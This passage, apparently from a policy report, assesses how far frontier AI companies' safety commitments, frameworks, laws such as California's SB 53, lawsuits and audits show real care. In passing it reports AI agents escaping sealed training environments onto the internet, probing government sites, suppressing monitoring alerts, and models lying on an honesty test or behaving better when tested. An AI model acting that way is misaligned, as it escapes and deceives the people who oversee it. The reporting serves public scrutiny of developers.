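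A high score is therefore of little use to a government that wants to know whether voluntary pledges work. It is more useful to a customer choosing between two companies, who has less reason to care why a company tests its models. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report, for instance after six months, what they have done on each commitment and what they changed as a result of making it. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments beside its actions, which at least let critics dispute particular entries.

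### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The promise sixteen companies made at Seoul to publish safety frameworks is easier to check. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gave them until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Ten of the sixteen signatories had published a framework when METR drew up a list shortly after the deadline, counting a draft from xAI. Of the other six, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, graded how fully the signatories had kept theirs and gave none of them more than a B-.

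The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (by then renamed Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, two years after the Seoul summit. Both had missed the deadline set for the Paris summit. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, but these were their own survey answers.

The Seoul commitments also include a much harder promise, that a company will not develop or release a model if it can't keep the risks below its own thresholds. Companies that now make stopping conditional on what rivals do have arguably abandoned this promise, though nobody is responsible for deciding whether they have. They can reply that the same document lets their approaches "evolve" as long as they publicly explain why.

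### Models released before their system cards

The Seoul signatories also said they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, which companies usually do in a system card. The commitments set no deadline, so a late card is not clearly a breach. But if the card appears weeks after the model's release, early customers use the model without that information until then.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders saw no results until xAI published a card about six weeks later. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March, about three weeks before its card, and described the early version as experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Google and OpenAI each relied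 on a label that the company itself had chosen.

In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer, and a dispute followed over whether this counted as a new model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on one difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a company spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later said it had done further tests, which it did not publish. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of the old one.

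xAI broke a promise that was unusually easy to check. In August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, it published a full framework that barred release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it writes and runs code by itself. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

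It was easy to check that 71.9 was more than 50, and that ease also gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their promises. OpenAI had more room to argue about its wording in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside analysts, including Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear, but again nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

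### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A commitment can include a specific number and still be vague. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to controlling superhuman AI, with its Superalignment team leading the work. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

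OpenAI promised alignment research 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years ending in July 2027. It did not say how much it would provide each year, so it could have provided almost none for three years and still claimed to be on schedule. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it did not cover computing power secured later. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. To check whether OpenAI kept the promise, an outsider would need to know how much computing power each research team used and decide which projects count as alignment research.

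The pledge probably helped OpenAI recruit for the team, because 20% sounded like a large, definite commitment. Candidates could have asked for a quarterly minimum and for someone outside management to confirm that it was met. Without these terms, OpenAI had little to lose by promising the 20%, and anyone who joined because of the promise risked never getting the computing power.

### What insiders reveal

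Outsiders know about the missing computing power because people inside OpenAI talked. Employees are often the only witnesses to a broken promise, so it matters whether they can speak safely. OpenAI gave its staff reason to wonder about this in the autumn of 2026, when it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The news broke on October 1.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety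 team members* (2026).

The researchers gave a very different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the company was still working out its rules for such investigations while this one was under way. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

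Jasmine Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its technical staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone working closely with outside evaluators may well break a confidentiality rule, especially one that is changing, and a careful developer has secrets it must protect. But a company that wanted less scrutiny could use the same rule as a pretext to dismiss them. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, perhaps partly to respect the former employees' privacy, so the dismissals alone should not change an outsider's opinion of the company much.

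OpenAI's later treatment of outside evaluators will be better evidence of whether it keeps its commitments. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give them continuing access similar to an employee's. The three researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify backing away from that promise. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied abandoning its commitment.

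The dismissals may also make it harder for outsiders to learn about future problems. OpenAI employees had been fairly outspoken, and 394 of them signed a petition about pacing the development of frontier AI. According to the letter, former colleagues have since become afraid to speak. If this is true, a lack of complaints is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

Staff have continued to talk to reporters. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for a November Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. She found that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that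 keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

The report has so many sources that a single person's grievance is unlikely to explain it. But people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, and their fears don't show that either company has broken a promise. A company that holds back a model because its staff consider it dangerous is doing what safety frameworks are meant to ensure. The report would count against the companies if they released those models without better safeguards.

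Resignations also need careful interpretation. *'Gambling with our lives': Another AI employee quits over safety concerns* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing in October, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). Giving up a job at a leading AI company is expensive, so he is very probably sincere. But someone could hold this belief about AI, and resign over it, whether their company was careful or careless.

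### Pauses, disclosures and a lost contract

Companies have sometimes accepted real disruption to their work, as OpenAI did when it paused training twice in 2026. It disclosed the first pause on August 18, although *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause itself to July. The second came after an AI agent in a sealed training environment got around its network restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot on the internet.

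The September pause was costly, but it did not interrupt the products that OpenAI sells. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running. But OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the incident happened and planned to start a new one with stronger measures to keep the model on task. Its monitoring system had raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. A developer with poor monitoring might have missed the incident and therefore not paused.

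OpenAI had other reasons to stop. It was under pressure from lawmakers after the Hugging Face breach, and another escape could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. Condon reported that OpenAI decided to halt on September 25, hours after it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. That timing suggests OpenAI was trying to limit the damage to its reputation. But OpenAI later said it had stopped on September 20, five days before that disclosure. If that date is right, concern about the incident itself is a better explanation, though OpenAI is the only source for the date.

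OpenAI's pause in September is more impressive when compared with what companies had promised. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each meant a pause that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would begin together on verifiable terms. None offered to pause before the others. OpenAI then stopped alone, but only for eleven days. This is good evidence that it will interrupt its work to repair a known fault, but much weaker evidence that it would give up months of progress because of a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident.

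Anthropic also made sacrifices when its own models escaped. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had broken out onto the internet. In response, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. According to the same Beijing newspaper article, two affected companies didn't know about the access until Anthropic told them, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time. That makes its disclosure better evidence of care than an admission after somebody else had found the problem. But OpenAI's disclosure had shown that such breaches come to light, which made silence riskier.

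In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, objecting to possible uses in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Anthropic kept its limits after the Pentagon had made the consequences clear. The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of the yearly revenue that Gallagher reports for the company, but a dispute with the government can harm a company far more than the loss of one contract.

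Anthropic may have benefited from its refusal, because many AI researchers and some customers dislike military uses of AI. The limits were also narrower than the refusal suggested. Reporters later pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic was willing to lose a contract to keep a limit in writing, but Amodei's answer suggests that the company can't always tell whether a customer respects it.

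### How much the motive matters

Suspicion about motives applies more strongly to warnings than to pauses. Burke, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, asked what the two companies stood to gain by announcing that their own systems could endanger humanity. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reported that Moreno, a US senator, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing. A warning is easy to issue and, although it may frighten investors, can advertise a powerful product much better than abandoning a training run can.

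Other motives still weaken the evidence from acts that require a sacrifice. Suppose that 80% of careful developers would pause after an embarrassing escape, and that 60% of careless ones would too because they fear new laws. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.3, about the same as for the ethics boards in the earlier example. If nobody outside the company knew about the escape, perhaps 60% of careful developers would pause but only 10% of careless ones, which gives a ratio of 6. These figures are invented, but they show why the circumstances of a pause matter as much as what the developer gives up by pausing.

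Customers and regulators can sometimes predict a company's behaviour without knowing its motive. A developer that stops training because it fears a scandal will probably stop again while journalists and lawmakers are watching, but it may not once they lose interest, or when a fault appears only in its private test results. A developer that cares about the danger itself would stop in those cases too. So far, however, outsiders have mostly been able to observe companies already under pressure.

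## Legal penalties for false or broken safety statements

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise risks losing some goodwill, but only if somebody notices. A law can add fines, damages or a court order, and let officials demand the documents that would prove the breach. California can now fine AI companies for breaking their own safety policies. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors also cover safety claims, and the sums at stake under those laws are much larger.

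Legal penalties make a statement more informative when careless developers are more likely to incur them. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by saying that it follows its safety policy, and a court would eventually find the statement false for 2% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones. If the penalty is $1 million, a careless developer expects to lose $400,000, so it still makes the statement. If the penalty is $500 million, a careless developer expects to lose $200 million and doesn't make the statement, while a careful one expects to lose $10 million and still does. Only the larger penalty makes the statement a way to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

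### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024 and signed a much narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. The law applies to any company that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

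A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, protection against theft, and the risks of models used only internally. The law doesn't say how strict the approach must be. Companies only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

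A large developer can incur a fine in four ways:

- It fails to publish or submit a required document. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release. A system card that arrives three weeks late, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, could now be a violation.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its framework.
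- It fails to comply with its framework.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering it.

A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely but carelessly believed its own assurance would have no defence. The exception covers only statements. A company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread it can still be fined, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

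SB 53 penalises a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, but the developer can weaken the framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### How much a $1 million fine can deter

Only California's attorney general can sue for these fines, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the main duties cover. A developer earning about $20 billion a year, roughly the figure Gallagher's reporting implied for Anthropic, takes in that much in less than half an hour. If holding back a model costs $100 million a week, as in the earlier example, avoiding a single fine would justify a delay of less than two hours.

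The total could be higher if a court found many violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. One release without the promised safeguards might count as a single violation or as a new one each day. Legislators originally proposed fines of up to $10 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have made violations easier to find.

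SB 53 gives the state other ways to find false or broken safety statements. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so the law would do little to protect someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over his communications with METR. The summaries and employees' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. Californian officials may soon know much more about a developer than its customers do, and customers will learn of a problem mainly if the officials act on it.

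### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that, in the group's view, OpenAI's framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company said it was "confident in our compliance". Its defence depended on the model being unable to work independently for long periods, which OpenAI acknowledged it had tested only by proxy because it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on benchmarks of autonomous work.

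The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the accusation remains unproven. A court hearing the case would have to interpret the framework's disputed wording, which OpenAI tried to clarify in the safety report it released with the model. The good-faith exception doesn't cover breaches of a framework, so OpenAI could owe a fine even if it was sincere, though its sincerity might reduce the amount.

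Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", tell the truth about it and follow it. The dispute does suggest that the law has made a difference, since a court could now rule that OpenAI had misread its own policy, whereas critics could only complain about it before 2026.

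### New York and the European Union

Other governments have taken a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law, SB 53, with those of New York and Illinois, which also cover safety frameworks and incident reports. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to SB 53. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI differs more from SB 53. It is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

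| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Ten topics; the company chooses how strict to be | Similar to California | Detailed requirements for managing risk |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Who can seek or impose fines | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, under the AI Act |
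| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | The Act's timetable allowed fines from August 2026 |

For a company earning $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the AI Act or supplying misleading information, but not simply for breaking a promise in the code. A company may decline to sign the code and show its compliance another way. Meta did so in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

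The European approach is better at preventing empty promises, because a signatory's framework has to meet criteria that the company didn't choose. It is less useful to a customer or journalist, who may see only a summary. Signing is also weak evidence of a company's safety work, since the company may have wanted the simplest route to compliance.

### Suits for deceiving the public

States can also sue under general consumer-protection law, which covers safety claims in advertisements as well as in formal frameworks. Florida did so in June 2026. The Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The state's ten counts include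 fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was "lying to Iowans" when it claimed ChatGPT was safe (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted policies covering the whole industry. The same legal approach had already won $942 million from Meta.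 The states have to show only that OpenAI misled consumers about a product they were using, not that it broke a safety framework.

California's own suit deals more directly with the safety of frontier models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that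 its agents had escaped.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI responded that he had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. If true, that is a reasonable complaint about the choice of defendant, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI described its oversight inaccurately.

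California's Unfair Competition Law allows at most $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53 does, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a companion false advertising statute for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted more than 100,000 violations. A court could count violations in a similar way if a developer repeated a false assurance to millions of customers.

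Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order.

None of these suits is yet good evidence that a company lied. Most attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI, which has the best-known chatbot, is an obvious target whether or not it is less careful than its rivals. Outsiders may eventually learn more from the documents that the parties have to hand over than from the accusations.

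### Safety claims made to investors

Anthropic took on another kind of liability when it offered shares to the public. It filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if such a filing misstated or left out a fact that mattered to the value of the shares, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, so people outside the safety team have a personal reason to check what the prospectus says about safety.

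The damages depend mainly on how far the shares fall below the offering price. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and they lost 10% of their value because a safety claim turned out to be false, it could owe up to $5 billion, or 5,000 times the largest single fine under SB 53. Investors can also sue over later statements, including ones in a safety framework or a blog post, but they must show the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

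Boeing's case suggests that a public safety claim can lead to a financial penalty when the company already has evidence against it. After the first of two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing publicly called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although an internal review had already found a safety problem in its flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, about 0.3% of its revenue for the year, to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them.

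Vague claims carry less legal risk than specific ones. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in the health insurer Cigna, which had said it had policies and procedures for complying with the law. The judges considered the statements too generic for investors to rely on. A court would probably also find "we take safety seriously" too generic, but it might not reach that conclusion about a specific claim such as "we tested this model for biological risks before release."

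Securities law also encourages companies to list everything that could go wrong, because investors can't easily sue over a danger they were told about. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are therefore weak evidence of unusual candour. The law protects shareholders rather than the public, so a company owes no damages under Section 11 for a false safety claim that never affects its share price, however dangerous the model is.

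### Whether liability makes promises weaker

If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, its lawyers will want it to promise less. SB 53 encourages this more than the European code does, because it lets companies decide how much to promise.

The best evidence for this worry among AI companies is that Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal frameworks from their more ambitious voluntary ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, objected that Anthropic's legal framework contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than legislators passed. A company can want a stricter law because it would also bind rivals, and still write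 its own legal commitments cautiously.

The separation may not fully protect the companies. SB 53 broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that a voluntary policy qualifies, whatever its title. The ban on misleading statements also applies to what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk.

Companies were also making vague promises before SB 53. xAI loosened its framework a month before Newsom signed the bill, and Google DeepMind loosened its own in the month of the signing. Their lawyers may have anticipated the law, but ordinary caution explains these changes at least as well. Nobody seems to have isolated SB 53's effect by comparing frameworks from before and after it. Researchers could compare developers just above and below the law's $500 million threshold, though there may be too few of them.

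*Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, by Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009), studied companies in 827 class actions over their disclosures and found that they responded by giving investors less information. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, by Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001), found that technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress gave companies more protection from suits over them in 1995. Forecasts of earnings differ from promises about dangerous models, but in both cases a company can avoid liability by being less specific.

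Liability could discourage AI companies from honestly reporting failures, as well as from making promises. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta's complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's own disclosures, including an October report that agents used inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

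Lawmakers can reduce this effect by requiring companies to disclose information they would otherwise withhold, as SB 53 does for serious incidents, or by specifying what a framework must contain. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If it accepts general descriptions, a developer can comply while committing to very little. Firm promises may then become rarer, but a developer that includes a precise one in its legally required framework, where breaking it could lead to a court case, will deserve more trust than one that makes the same promise in a blog post.

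## Who pays the auditor: experiments and mandatory audits

A court can punish a developer for breaking its safety framework only if someone discovers the violation, and lawmakers and companies increasingly want auditors to look for violations. But companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from audits of polluting factories in India. The best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from a New York City law on hiring software.

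### The audit chain

An audit has six steps: somebody sets a standard, an auditor gets the job, the company gives the auditor access, the auditor reaches a finding, somebody publishes it, and somebody else acts on it. The company can still have a report to show if any one of these steps fails.

| Link | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Standard | The company writes a standard that it already meets |
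| Auditor | The company picks a lenient firm, or one that badly wants next year's contract |
| Access | The auditor tests an older model than the one on sale, or sees only the documents the company selected |
| Finding | The auditor softens a bad result, or treats finding nothing as proof that nothing is wrong |
| Publication | The company publishes a flattering summary, or only the good reports |
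| Consequence | Nobody with power over the company reads the report |

Even if each of the six links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about half the time. Outsiders usually see only the published report, which may include little about the earlier links. New York's law leaves several of the links unspecified. It lets the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

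### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollution in the air and water, and sends the results to the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Auditors have to renew their certification every two years, can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report.

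Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants of the relevant type around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the ordinary rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of changes that ran for two years:

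- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

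Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 61% |
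| Readings falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

The ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles in chimney smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the engineers' readings. The auditors had apparently picked numbers that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

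These figures also give a likelihood ratio based on measurement, which is rare in this subject. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, about 65% of illegal readings passed as legal under the ordinary system, so a clean result had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, little better than that of the ethics boards in the earlier example. On the same assumption, about 14% of illegal readings passed under the new system, and the ratio was about 7. The auditors' methods and qualifications were the same in both systems.

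In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution when someone other than the plant had assigned and paid them. An auditor's reputation is therefore weak protection, because the same firm can report honestly on one client but not on another.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the ordinary group. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit is 30. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and it was clear only for water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation but often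 did for a huge one. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the estimated reduction, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their most extreme readings are capped.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money and still file false reports.

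J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring auditors to be randomly assigned. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee.

### What should carry over to AI

The same conflict of interest should arise in AI audits, since it doesn't depend on what is being audited. A firm that audits an AI developer and hopes to be rehired next year has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. A government could charge every frontier developer a fee, use the money to pay auditors, and assign the auditors itself. The six companies that signed the White House accord are instead due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, which is closer to Gujarat's ordinary system than to the reformed one.

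Random assignment would be harder to arrange because very few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. A new auditor might also need months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work of this kind. An evaluator such as METR wouldn't be fully independent even with central payment if it still needed a developer's goodwill to see the models.

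The re-checks are the part least likely to transfer to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number. Some claims about AI can also be re-checked. Another team could rerun a jailbreak test on the same version of a model, or trigger a security alarm to see whether anyone responds. But nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe next year. Two honest auditors could give very different estimates, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had been lenient, and a regulator would have no true figure to base a bonus on. A model might also detect that it was being tested and behave better than usual, in which case the audit and the re-check would be wrong in the same direction.

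A regulator could re-check the factual parts of an AI audit but not its overall judgement of risk. That would catch invented results, which were the main problem in Gujarat. But auditors might then neglect harder questions in favour of those the regulator can re-check.

Truthful audits reduced pollution only at plants that expected serious punishment. An AI developer facing a fine of at most $1 million has much less reason to respond to a bad report than a factory that could lose its electricity.

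### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial software. Each year, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people by sex and race, and must post a summary of the results online. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

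The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though not as proof. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply, though it may then face a lawsuit under other laws.

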